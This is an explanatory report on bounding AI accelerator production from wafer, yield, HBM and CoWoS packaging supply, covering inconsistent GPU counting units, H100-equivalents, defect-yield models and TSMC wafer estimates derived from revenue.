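# Bounding AI accelerator production from wafers, yields, memory and packaging capacity

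## What goes into an AI accelerator, and why count the inputs?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100, released in late 2022, is probably the best known, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. These companies seldom publish how many accelerators they make, so analysts count the inputs instead: wafers of logic chips, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and capacity on the packaging lines that join the two. Every accelerator uses some of each input, so the supply of each one limits how many accelerators could have been made. The lowest of these limits is the upper bound on production.

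To see where the ceilings come from, it helps to follow a single H100 through production.

### From blank wafer to finished package

An H100 begins as a wafer, a blank disc of silicon 300 mm across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds many copies of one circuit side by side on the wafer at Fab 18, its plant in Tainan. Each copy will become a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a supply-chain analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the die's area as 814 mm². That is close to the maximum for an ordinary die, because a lithography machine can expose only about 26 by 33 mm at once (858 mm², the reticle limit). A wafer has room for only a few dozen dies of this size, and some will have defects.

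Very few firms can do this step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, assumes TSMC has 85 to 95% of the world's capacity for logic wafers of the 5 nm class and finer, the class the H100 needs.

Testers then check the dies, and saws cut the wafer apart, a step called dicing. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and dicing. The dies that pass can go on to packaging, but they don't have to do so immediately. In mid-2023, Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before the later stages could absorb them. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC kept the wafers, almost fully processed, in a die bank until packaging capacity became available.

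Different companies make the memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies, typically eight in the H100's generation, on top of a base die that controls them. The maker tests each stack before it is joined to a processor, and SK hynix, the Korean company that pioneered HBM, calls it the prime example of a "known good stacked die". An H100 package has six positions for stacks around the logic die. In the main version, five hold working stacks of 16 GB each, for a total of 80 GB, and the sixth holds dummy silicon for structural support. Counting positions from a photograph would therefore overstate the H100's memory use by a fifth. Patel and colleagues estimated that SK hynix had over 95% of the market for the H100's type of HBM when the chip was new. Nvidia now buys from Micron and Samsung as well.

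The logic die and the stacks then have to meet. Each stack has a data connection 1,024 bits wide, sixteen times the width of an ordinary server memory module's, and neither a circuit board nor the base of a normal package can carry wiring that dense. The solution is an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains copper wiring but no transistors. TSMC's name for the whole joining process is CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, and the name gives the order of events. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, set out the steps for the version that the H100 uses:

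1. TSMC makes the interposers on a silicon wafer of their own, with copper-filled holes running down into it.
2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that holds them.
3. Resin fills the gaps and encases the dies. Grinding then thins the interposer to about 100 micrometres, which exposes the copper-filled holes from below.
4. Solder bumps go on the underside, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate modules.
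5. Each module goes onto a package substrate, the base through which the finished component connects to a circuit board.

*CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, gives the same sequence in outline. The parts are joined on a wafer, so analysts state packaging capacity in wafers per month and must then work out how many packages fit on each wafer. The expensive parts go in before the process ends, so a package that fails wastes a good logic die and five good memory stacks.

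That second feature also helps explain why so few companies compete with TSMC here. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE and Amkor, have similar technology, but Patel and colleagues point out that they must buy the interposer from a foundry such as UMC. Industry analysts cited by Shilov (2023) in *TSMC* say that OSATs earn thin margins on this work and can lose hundreds or even thousands of dollars of components on a single bad package.

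The last steps are final assembly and testing. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about eight weeks to get from the start of packaging to a finished, tested product. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. The rest of the report's supplier list is short, with two named foundries (TSMC and Samsung), three memory makers, and CoWoS for packaging. An industry this concentrated would be easy to audit if the companies disclosed their records.

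### Why output has to be inferred

Accelerator companies mostly don't publish unit counts. Nvidia reports its results in two segments, one of which, Compute & Networking, combines AI accelerators with network equipment, software and products for cars. It also reports revenue by market, but again only in dollars. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) lists $106 billion for Compute & Networking, $107.6 billion for the Data Center business, and nearly $20 billion for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. (One would expect Compute & Networking to include all Data Center revenue, but the Data Center figure is larger, so Nvidia evidently defines the two categories differently.) Converting the $20 billion into a number of accelerators requires a price per accelerator and an estimate of how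 much of the revenue came from other products.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity either. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on a 2023 earnings call that capacity would double the following year, but Shilov quotes him as saying, "I will not give you the exact number". Memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately. Executives occasionally disclose totals, which are valuable for testing estimates, but they do so at irregular intervals and choose what the totals cover.

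### The smallest ceiling

Let $N$ be the number of accelerators made in some period. Then

$$N \le \min(L, P, M)$$

where $L$, $P$ and $M$ are the logic, packaging and memory bounds. In words, nobody can make more accelerators than the scarcest input allows. Each bound is the supply of the input, divided by the amount that one accelerator uses, with an adjustment for losses:

$$L = \frac{W d\, y\, q}{k}, \qquad P = C p\, q, \qquad M = \frac{H q}{h}$$

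Here $W$ is the number of logic wafers, $d$ the dies on each, $y$ the share of dies that work, and $k$ the logic dies in one accelerator. $C$ is the number of packaging wafers and $p$ the packages on each. $H$ is the number of HBM stacks and $h$ the stacks in one accelerator. Finally, $q$ is the share of packages that survive packaging. It appears in all three because a failed package wastes all three inputs.

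As a made-up example, suppose a maker has 100 logic wafers, 150 packaging wafers and 18,000 HBM stacks in one year. Each logic wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70% work, and each packaging wafer has room for 25 packages. Each accelerator uses one logic die and five stacks, and 5% of packages fail.

| Input | Enough for | After packaging losses |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 4,200 accelerators | 3,990 |
| Packaging | 3,750 accelerators | 3,562 |
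| Memory | 3,600 accelerators | 3,420 |

Memory is the binding input, so the maker can finish at most 3,420 accelerators. Doubling the logic wafers would not raise that limit. Raising the memory supply by 11%, to 20,000 stacks, would raise the memory bound to 3,800, but packaging would then limit output to 3,562, only 4% more than before. A lower packaging yield would reduce all three bounds in proportion without changing their order.

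The inequality is close to a truism, but it holds only if "supply" means everything available in the period, including dies left in a die bank from last year and packaging done by a company the analyst overlooked.

A bound can also be true but too loose to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM by value, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers. A separate Epoch AI calculation puts the first two shares above 90% and the logic share at about 12%. Most advanced logic wafers go into phones and other processors, and Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm-family wafers than the four designers combined. If the first estimates are right, a bound that assumes every advanced wafer went into accelerators would be roughly ten times what the four actually made. The packaging bound would be only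 about 15% above their output and the memory bound about 11%, so analysts spend most of their effort on packaging and memory.

The input that limits production can shift between CoWoS packaging and HBM. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the lack of AI processors on "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity." By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers were using 97% of HBM and 84% of CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's figures.

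### Bounds, estimates and forecasts

People often quote three different kinds of number as "production capacity", but only one of them can be used to set an upper limit on how many accelerators a company could have made.

An upper bound uses the value of each uncertain input that allows the most production. Suppose the analyst in the invented example knows only that the maker had between 16,000 and 20,000 HBM stacks. The upper bound has to use 20,000. Packaging then limits production, and the bound is 3,562 accelerators. This bound would be loose but correct if the maker turned out to have made 3,000, and wrong if it had made 3,600.

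A central estimate uses the most likely value for every quantity, including how the inputs were divided among products. For example, if the most likely supply is 18,000 memory stacks, with a tenth going into other products, the rest are enough for 3,078 accelerators after losses. Actual production may well be higher without any wrongdoing, so someone who treats this estimate as the maximum could wrongly accuse a company of hiding the difference.

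A capacity forecast predicts what production lines will be able to do later. Patel and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that Nvidia was ramping up towards shipping about 400,000 H100s a quarter, which was a prediction about a rate. They also noted that TSMC's new packaging plant in Zhunan had floor space for perhaps a million wafers a year across several packaging technologies, but that TSMC had installed far too few tools to process that many. The plant's capacity was therefore well below what its floor space allowed, and a plant's output can be lower than its capacity. Even a forecast that comes true can mislead if the reader applies the rate at the end of the year to the whole year. Suppose the invented packaging line grows steadily from 10 wafers in January to 15 in December. It processes 150 wafers over the year, but multiplying the December rate by twelve gives 180, which raises the packaging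 bound from 3,562 to 4,275.

### Working from revenue instead

Another way to estimate the number of accelerators is to split a designer's AI hardware revenue among the products on sale, then divide each product's share by its price. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia and AMD in its dataset of chip sales.

Dividing revenue by price doesn't involve wafers or yields, but it has other sources of error. The most obvious is the price itself. Epoch AI's range for the average H100 or H200 in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, so a billion dollars of sales could mean anywhere from about 31,000 to 40,000 accelerators. The split of revenue among products is partly guesswork, especially in quarters when one generation replaces another, and some of the revenue pays for server parts and software. Revenue also measures sales, not production. In April 2025, the United States restricted exports of the H20, a chip that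 Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Epoch estimates that this left 600,000 to 700,000 finished units without a buyer, and those units did not appear in sales figures.

The two methods can check each other. Epoch converts its revenue-based chip counts into the wafers, packaging and memory the chips must have required, then compares the result with estimated supply. If the counts implied that the four designers had used 130% of the world's HBM, something in the model would have to be wrong. The check is weaker than it looks because both sides use some of the same sources. SemiAnalysis, for example, supplies both price estimates for the revenue model and wafer counts for the supply comparison.

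### Where a production figure would go

Input counts already have one use in policy. US rules on licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China call for evidence that the exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives this test as one reason for converting accelerator counts into quantities of wafers and memory.

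An international agreement on AI would require more of production estimates, because inspectors would use them in a chip balance. This is an account of the accelerators that a country or company holds: opening stock, plus production and imports, less exports and retirements. Inspectors compare the total with the stock they find, and a mismatch means that an entry is wrong or that accelerators have gone missing.

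The production entry is important because accelerators are first counted there. If a factory makes accelerators off the books and sends them straight to a hidden site, they appear in neither the production entry nor the stock that inspectors see, so the account still balances. An outside bound on production limits the number that could be hidden this way to the gap between the bound and the declared figure. In the invented example, the ceiling is 3,562, so a maker who declared 3,000 accelerators could hide another 400 without exceeding it.

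## What counts as one accelerator?

A production figure and an input bound are comparable only if they use the same unit, and companies have not agreed on one. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units), and in 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the word both for a single logic die and for a package containing two of them. Other companies announce "chips", and server makers count boards or racks. The package is the most convenient unit for bounds because each one uses a fixed number of memory stacks and a fixed area on the packaging line.

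### From die to rack

An H100 has one logic die in one package, so counting dies gives the same total as counting packages. Its successor, Blackwell, has two logic dies per package. Packages then go onto modules and boards. In the GB200 and GB300, a board carries two Blackwell packages and one Grace, Nvidia's central processor (CPU), a combination Nvidia calls a superchip. An NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 packages, 144 logic dies and 576 HBM stacks. A "Blackwell system" could therefore mean anything from one package to 72. Epoch AI considers the NVL72 by far the most popular form of Blackwell.

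| Product | Packages in one unit | Logic dies per package | HBM stacks per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| GB200 or GB300 superchip | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 2 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 2 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra (March 2025 plan) | 1 | 4 | 16 |
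| AMD MI300X | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| AMD MI350X or MI355X | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1 | 1 (a whole wafer) | 0 |

The Ascend rows are the least certain. Their stack counts assume 16 GB per stack, which fits total memory of 64 GB for the 910B and 128 GB for the 910C. The table leaves out dies that do no AI computing, such as CPUs and the input/output dies that handle a package's connections. Rubin has two input/output dies beside its logic dies, and they need wafers too.

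The number of logic dies in a package ranges from one to eight, mostly for engineering reasons. AMD builds the MI300X from eight small compute dies, whereas Nvidia builds Rubin from two, each close to the reticle limit in size. Counting dies would therefore make one MI300X count as four Rubins.

### How Nvidia changed its count

The number in an Nvidia rack's name originally counted packages. Huang announced a different rule in a March 2025 speech, which Rev transcribed as *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. He said Blackwell is really two GPUs in one chip: "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong." He objected that the old count confused the naming of NVLink, the network that joins GPUs within a rack. From then on, each die would count as a GPU, although Blackwell racks would keep their names. Under the new rule, Nvidia named the first Rubin rack, due in late 2026, the Vera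 Rubin NVL144 and the Rubin Ultra rack, planned for 2027, the NVL576.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, converted the new names back into packages. The NVL144 had 72, exactly as many as the GB200 NVL72, and the NVL576 had 144, with four dies in each. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the roadmap as a rise from 72 GPUs to 144 and then 576. That is an eightfold increase, but the number of packages in a rack would only double. (Patel and colleagues suggested, sarcastically, that AMD should start claiming 64 GPUs for a server with eight MI300X packages.)

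Less than a year later, Nvidia went back to counting packages in its rack names. NVIDIA (2026) called the rack the Vera Rubin NVL72 in the press release that launched the Rubin platform on 5 January 2026, and listed 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The company gave no reason for the change. The release gives 50 petaflops of 4-bit computing for each GPU, the same figure that Patel and colleagues had given for a package with two dies, which confirms that a "Rubin GPU" was a package again.

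The two conventions can also give the same number for different machines. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* reports that at the January launch Huang described a Rubin "pod" of 1,152 GPUs. The pod has 16 racks of 72 packages, or 2,304 dies in total. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues reported signs of a future rack called the NVL1,152, which would have had 288 packages and 1,152 dies.

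### Six million GPUs, three million packages

Huang gave his best-known shipment figure at an Nvidia conference in Washington on 28 October 2025, while the March rule was still in force. He said the company had already shipped 6 million Blackwells in roughly the first three and a half quarters of production, compared with 4 million GPUs for Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, over its whole life. He also gave a figure of 20 million GPUs for Blackwell and early Rubin, covering business through 2026. All these totals excluded China.

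The transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025) includes the explanation that each Blackwell "has two GPUs in it in one large package". The slide's small print, quoted by Epoch AI, was clearer: "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". The 6 million GPUs were therefore 6 million dies in 3 million packages, and the 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs would be 10 million packages. Hopper's 4 million needs no conversion, because a Hopper package has only one logic die. Blackwell and early Rubin would therefore outnumber Hopper by five to one in dies, but by 2.5 to one in packages.

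Nvidia's revenue rules out the other possible reading of the spoken sentence, that the company had shipped 6 million packages with two GPUs in each. Epoch AI lists $111 billion of compute revenue for February to October 2025, and Nvidia had reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter before. Even if Blackwell accounted for all $122 billion, 6 million packages would have sold for at most about $20,000 each, less than the $25,000 average that Huang's figures imply for Hopper. Three million packages would have sold for at most about $41,000 each, which fits Epoch's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200. Epoch's separate estimate of shipments, about 2.5 million packages, is also much closer to 3 million than to 6 million.

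Press reports repeated the large numbers. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gave the forecast as 20 million "GPUs". *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip* (Sun, 2025) put 20 million "Blackwell Chips" in its headline, which would be twice the real figure in the terms Nvidia's slide uses. The summary printed above the transcript wrongly presents the 6 million already shipped as a forecast of "units" for the first five quarters.

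Huang counted GPUs in two ways that day. He described the NVLink 72 system as having 72 GPUs, which counts each package as one GPU, but described a Rubin tray as having "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs", which counts each package as two. Reporting on the same event, TrendForce (2025) described the Vera Rubin superchip as one CPU with two Rubin GPUs, again counting packages.

### H100-equivalents

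A count of packages treats a Trainium2 and a Rubin as equals, although the Rubin can do far more computing. Analysts who want to add up computing power instead of objects usually convert each product into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses this formula:

$$E = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of accelerators of type $i$, and $r_i$ is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that one can perform per second. A TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

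"Dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Nvidia's headline figures usually include that speedup, which doubles them. Patel and colleagues point out that the H100's advertised 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second are really 989 trillion. Because 1,979 trillion is also the H100's dense 8-bit rate, using the wrong specification can give a plausible answer.

Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because AI companies now use them widely to train and run models. For most chips the choice makes little difference, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed of both the chip and the H100, so their ratio stays the same. An exception is the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese designer Cambricon, which reportedly performs 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 0.26 of an H100, and 345 trillion at 16 bits, or 0.35 of an H100. A shipment of 100,000 could therefore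 count as 26,000 or 35,000 H100e. A chip's specification may also be uncertain. Published 16-bit rates for the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, or 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100.

Newer number formats make the problem worse. Rubin's 50 petaflops is a 4-bit figure, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode to compare it with. Dividing that figure by the H100's 8-bit rate would make one Rubin equal to about 25 H100s, but part of the gain would come from using shorter numbers.

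The formula also ignores memory. An H200 has 141 GB and six HBM stacks, compared with 80 GB and five stacks for an H100, yet each counts as one H100e. H100e can also be a poor measure of manufacturing inputs. The H20, a slowed-down Hopper, counts as about 0.15 H100e at its permitted speed but still uses a full-sized Hopper logic die. A million H20s would therefore use a million dies but add only about 150,000 H100e to the total.

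Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, compares hardware for inference, the running of trained models. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

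The index should be a better guide to what a stock of accelerators can do, but it is harder to apply to factory output. Communication between chips depends on the server or rack as well as the package, so a package may have no single score when it leaves the packaging line. H100e already has a small version of this problem, because Nvidia rates a Blackwell GPU about 10% higher in a GB200 or GB300 than in a standalone B200 or B300. An analyst should therefore work out the number of packages first, then convert it to H100e or an index score.

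### One production run, three totals

The same output can be correctly reported as different numbers of accelerators, depending on the unit counted. Suppose a maker finishes 72,000 Blackwell packages in a quarter and builds all of them into GB200 superchips. The designer counts dies and announces 144,000 GPUs. The company that assembles the boards reports 36,000 superchips. An analyst, using about 2.5 H100e per package, publishes 180,000 H100e.

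Now suppose an inspector knows that the maker received 600,000 HBM stacks. At eight stacks each, these are enough for 75,000 packages before losses. If the inspector takes the designer's 144,000 to mean packages, the maker appears to have a secret source of memory almost as large as the known one. The analyst's 180,000, read the same way, would imply an even larger secret source. If the inspector takes the assembler's 36,000 to mean packages, more than half of the memory appears to be unaccounted for. Converting each figure to packages gives 72,000, which is just below the bound, as expected.

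### What a count must state

A usable count needs a unit, variant, stage of completion, date and territory. The unit should convert to packages without guesswork.

The variant matters because products with similar names can use different inputs. The B200 and B300 both have eight memory stacks, but each stack contains eight memory dies in the B200 and 12 in the B300. Company totals can also include products that are not AI accelerators for data centres. Cambricon's annual report gives a single 2025 sales figure of 117,436 units for all its product lines, and Epoch AI infers that about 7,200 of these were small, cheap chips for other devices.

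The stage of completion means whether a unit has been packaged, tested, shipped, sold or installed. Cambricon produced 127,673 units in 2025, about 10,000 more than it sold. Amazon reported in February 2026 that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. The figure's date is also unclear. Amazon released it with results for the quarter that ended on 31 December, but Epoch AI thinks it is a count as of 5 February, the day of publication.

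Territory can mean where accelerators were made or where they were sold. Huang's figure of 4 million Hoppers excluded sales to China, and analysts cited by Reuters put H20 shipments at about 1 million in 2024 alone. A wafer-based estimate of worldwide Hopper production should therefore be well above 4 million. Place of manufacture needs its own entry because a national chip balance has to record production and imports separately.

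Stated in full, Huang's October figure is 6 million Blackwell logic dies in 3 million packages, shipped from the start of production to late October 2025, excluding sales to China. It does not separate Blackwell variants and gives no place of manufacture.

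## How many usable logic dies does a wafer yield?

The logic bound depends on how many dies fit on a wafer, what share of them work, and how many wafers the foundry made. Geometry gives the number of dies per wafer to within a few. The share that work depends on defect rates, for which the best public figures date from 2020. Analysts have to infer the number of wafers from TSMC's revenue. The H100 is a convenient example because each package has only one logic die.

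### Fitting rectangles on a circle

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm². Dividing that by the H100 die's 814 mm² gives 86.8, but no foundry could get 86 dies from the wafer, because dies are rectangles and any that overlap the edge are useless. The usual estimate subtracts a term for the edge:

$$d \approx \frac{\pi D^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi D}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

Here $D$ is the wafer's diameter and $A$ is the die's area. The second term, the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, is roughly the number of dies lost at the edge. For the H100 the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole dies. The outermost ring of a wafer is also unusable. Epoch AI allows 3 mm for it, which reduces $D$ to 294 mm and the count to 60.

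Large dies lose a much larger share of their theoretical count to the wafer's edge than small ones do. The edge correction removes 27% of the count for the H100, but only 9% for a 100 mm² phone processor.

The formula is an approximation, and a real layout can fit slightly more dies. If the H100 die measured 26 by 31.3 mm, a regular grid with one die centered in the 294 mm circle would hold 67 whole dies. Moving the grid sideways by half a die would reduce that to 62. A foundry will choose the better position, so a strict upper bound should allow for a few more than 63. The central estimates below use 60.

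### From defects to yield

A stray particle or a flaw in one layer can ruin a circuit. Defect density, written $D_0$, is the average number of such defects per square centimetre. The H100 die covers 8.14 cm², so at a $D_0$ of 0.1 the average die has 0.814 defects. Some dies have several defects and others have none, so fewer than 81% of dies fail.

The number of dies without defects depends on how the defects are spread. A wafer with 60 H100 dies would have about 49 defects on those dies. If each defect landed at random, about 27 dies would have none. If all 49 landed on the same 15 dies, the other 45 would have none. Clustering therefore raises yield, and the standard yield models differ mainly in how much clustering they assume.

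*Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* presents these models as one family. Let $\lambda_0 = A D_0$ be the average number of defects per die. The simplest member is the Poisson model, in which every die has the same expected number of defects and they fall independently. In the others, the expected number $\lambda$ varies from die to die according to some distribution $P(\lambda)$, and the yield is the Poisson result averaged over that distribution:

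$$Y = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda} P(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

Murphy's model uses a triangular distribution, which rises from zero to a peak at $\lambda_0$ and falls back to zero at $2\lambda_0$. The negative binomial model uses a gamma distribution, whose width depends on a clustering parameter $\alpha$, with a small $\alpha$ meaning strong clustering. The table gives the share of H100-size dies with no defects.

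| Model | Yield formula | $D_0$ = 0.05 | $D_0$ = 0.1 | $D_0$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | $e^{-\lambda_0}$ | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| Murphy | $\left(\frac{1-e^{-\lambda_0}}{\lambda_0}\right)^2$ | 67% | 47% | 24% |
| Negative binomial, $\alpha$ = 2 | $\left(1+\frac{\lambda_0}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$ | 69% | 51% | 30% |

The choice of model hardly matters when defect density is low, but at a $D_0$ of 0.2 the negative binomial model gives about one and a half times as many good dies as the Poisson model. The negative binomial result approaches the Poisson one as $\alpha$ increases. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* states that clustering effectively disappears at an $\alpha$ of 4 or 5, but for a die this large and a $D_0$ of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 5 still gives a yield of 47%, three percentage points above Poisson.

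*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors built from several dies, uses the negative binomial model and describes it as one of the two most widely used. The other, Seeds' model, has the same formula but a different meaning for $\alpha$. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) multiplies the negative binomial yield by the dies per wafer and rounds down to get the number of working dies. It gives both $D_0$ and $\alpha$ as ranges for each manufacturing process, which seems wise, since outsiders rarely know either. The Poisson model is a poor choice for an upper bound because it gives the lowest yield of the three, so the result could be below true output.

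### Selling dies with defects

These percentages are for perfect dies, but Nvidia can also use some dies with defects. The H100's die has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do most of the computing, but the main version uses only 132. According to a specification list from the hardware site Wccftech, it also uses 10 of the die's 12 memory controllers and 50 of its 60 MB of shared cache. If a defect lands in a surplus part, Nvidia can switch that part off and still sell the die, which is called die harvesting.

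A simple model shows how much harvesting helps. Suppose that a share $r$ of the die's area is repairable, so that a defect there costs nothing, while any defect in the rest is fatal. With Poisson defects, the saleable yield is

$$Y_{\text{sale}} = e^{-(1-r) A D_0}$$

If 60% of the H100 die is repairable, only 3.26 cm² is vulnerable. At a $D_0$ of 0.1, the yield rises from 44% to 72%, and a wafer with 60 dies gives Nvidia 43 sellable dies instead of 27. The 60% is an illustrative assumption. The yield would be 61% if 40% of the die were repairable, and 85% if 80% were.

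Harvesting also makes the choice of yield model matter less. Murphy's model gives 73% and the negative binomial model 74% when applied to the vulnerable area alone, so the gap between the highest and lowest results shrinks from about six percentage points to two.

The simple model allows unlimited repairs, but the H100 has only 12 spare multiprocessors. This difference hardly matters at this defect density, because the average die has about half a defect in its repairable area, far fewer than 12 spares can cover. Nvidia may also use the spares to replace blocks that work but run too slowly or draw too much power. The H200 has less slack in its memory controllers, because it uses all six memory stacks and so presumably needs every controller.

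Dies that miss the standard for the main product may still qualify for a lesser one, a practice called binning. The PCIe version of the H100 runs with 114 multiprocessors, and Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, writes that dies unable to run 132 reliably can ship in this version. Its blog is a weak source for how Nvidia sorts its dies, but the specifications are consistent with the claim. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of personal slides by Lynskey, also lists the H20 and the H800, a version limited by export rules, as products of the same die. A bound on packages has to include every bin. If 72% of dies qualified for the main product and another 5% only for the PCIe card, the yield to use would be 77%.

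Cerebras depends completely on repair because its processor is a single die the size of a wafer. *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the area of the second-generation processor as 46,255 mm². At a $D_0$ of 0.1, each processor would have about 46 defects, and the chance of one having none would be practically zero. Cerebras builds the processor from hundreds of thousands of tiny cores, with spare cores and links to route around the defective ones.

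### What a reported yield refers to

Press reports of a 44% yield and a 72% yield could both be correct for the same wafer, if 44% is the share of perfect dies and 72% is the share that Nvidia can sell. An analyst who mistakes 72% for the perfect share and then adds a correction for harvesting gets 88%, which overstates the number of usable dies by more than a fifth. Treating 44% as the saleable share understates that number by almost two-fifths. "Yield" can also include packaging losses, which need a separate allowance.

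Even a correct yield figure means little without the die size. TSMC reported in 2019 that an early 5 nm test chip yielded 80%. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* converted this into 1.271 defects per square centimetre, which implies a test chip of about 18 mm². The article calculated that a 100 mm² phone processor would have yielded 32% at that defect density. Under the same model, which appears to be Murphy's, an H100-size die would have yielded less than 1%.

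### Public evidence on TSMC's defects

TSMC's 5 nm process improved quickly after that. In *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (August 2020), Cutress read a defect density of about 0.10 to 0.11 off a graph that TSMC had shown at a symposium. TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter. The 7 nm process had reached 0.09 three quarters after entering high-volume production. The $D_0$ of 0.1 used above is based on these figures.

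They are at best a rough guide to the H100. Nvidia makes it on 4N, a customised descendant of the 5 nm process, and launched it two years after the symposium, by which time the defect density may well have been lower. But the first 5 nm products were phone processors, and a density measured on small dies may not apply to very large ones. TSMC began reporting 7 nm defect densities separately for mobile chips and for larger high-performance chips, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*.

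There seems to be no public figure for 3 nm defect density in defects per square centimetre. In April 2025, TSMC showed defect curves for its 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm processes side by side, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* could describe them only relative to one another. TSMC claimed that 2 nm had fewer defects than 3 nm at the same stage of development. There is also more than one 3 nm process. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) write in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the first variant had yield problems and that customers moved to a simpler and cheaper successor.

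Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty by using die yields of 50 to 85% for advanced processes, with lower values for larger dies. In the simple harvesting model, that range corresponds to defect densities from about 0.2 (double the old 5 nm figure) down to 0.05 (half of it). The range is reasonable for an estimate, but none of these yields comes from TSMC or the chip designers.

### Counting wafers from revenue

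TSMC reports how many wafers it ships in total. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) gives 4.476 million for the third quarter of 2026. The company doesn't break that number down by process, but it does report each process's share of wafer revenue, so analysts divide revenue by price:

$$W_{\text{node}} = \frac{\text{wafer revenue} \times \text{share from the node}}{\text{price per wafer}}$$

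A "node" is a generation of manufacturing process, such as 5 nm or 3 nm. The 5 nm node includes the versions that TSMC markets as 4 nm, which Nvidia uses for Hopper and Blackwell.

The share applies to wafer revenue, which is smaller than total revenue because TSMC also sells packaging and other services. TSMC (2026) reported total revenue of $33.73 billion and a 3 nm share of 28% for the fourth quarter of 2025. Their product is $9.4 billion, but Epoch AI's figure for 3 nm wafer revenue is $8.01 billion. Using total revenue would overstate the wafer count by about 18%.

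The price is harder to determine. Epoch's central values are $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer (range $16,000 to $19,000) and $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer (range $17,000 to $22,000). The table shows the 2025 wafer counts that the central prices imply, next to SemiAnalysis's separate estimates of 3 nm shipments.

| 2025 | 5 nm revenue | 5 nm wafers | 3 nm revenue | 3 nm wafers | 3 nm wafers (SemiAnalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
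| Q1 | $7.74bn | 442,000 | $4.87bn | 244,000 | 215,000 |
| Q2 | $9.33bn | 533,000 | $6.03bn | 302,000 | 285,000 |
| Q3 | $10.81bn | 617,000 | $6.64bn | 332,000 | 300,000 |
| Q4 | $10.08bn | 576,000 | $8.01bn | 400,000 | 385,000 |
| Year | $37.96bn | 2,168,000 | $25.55bn | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 |

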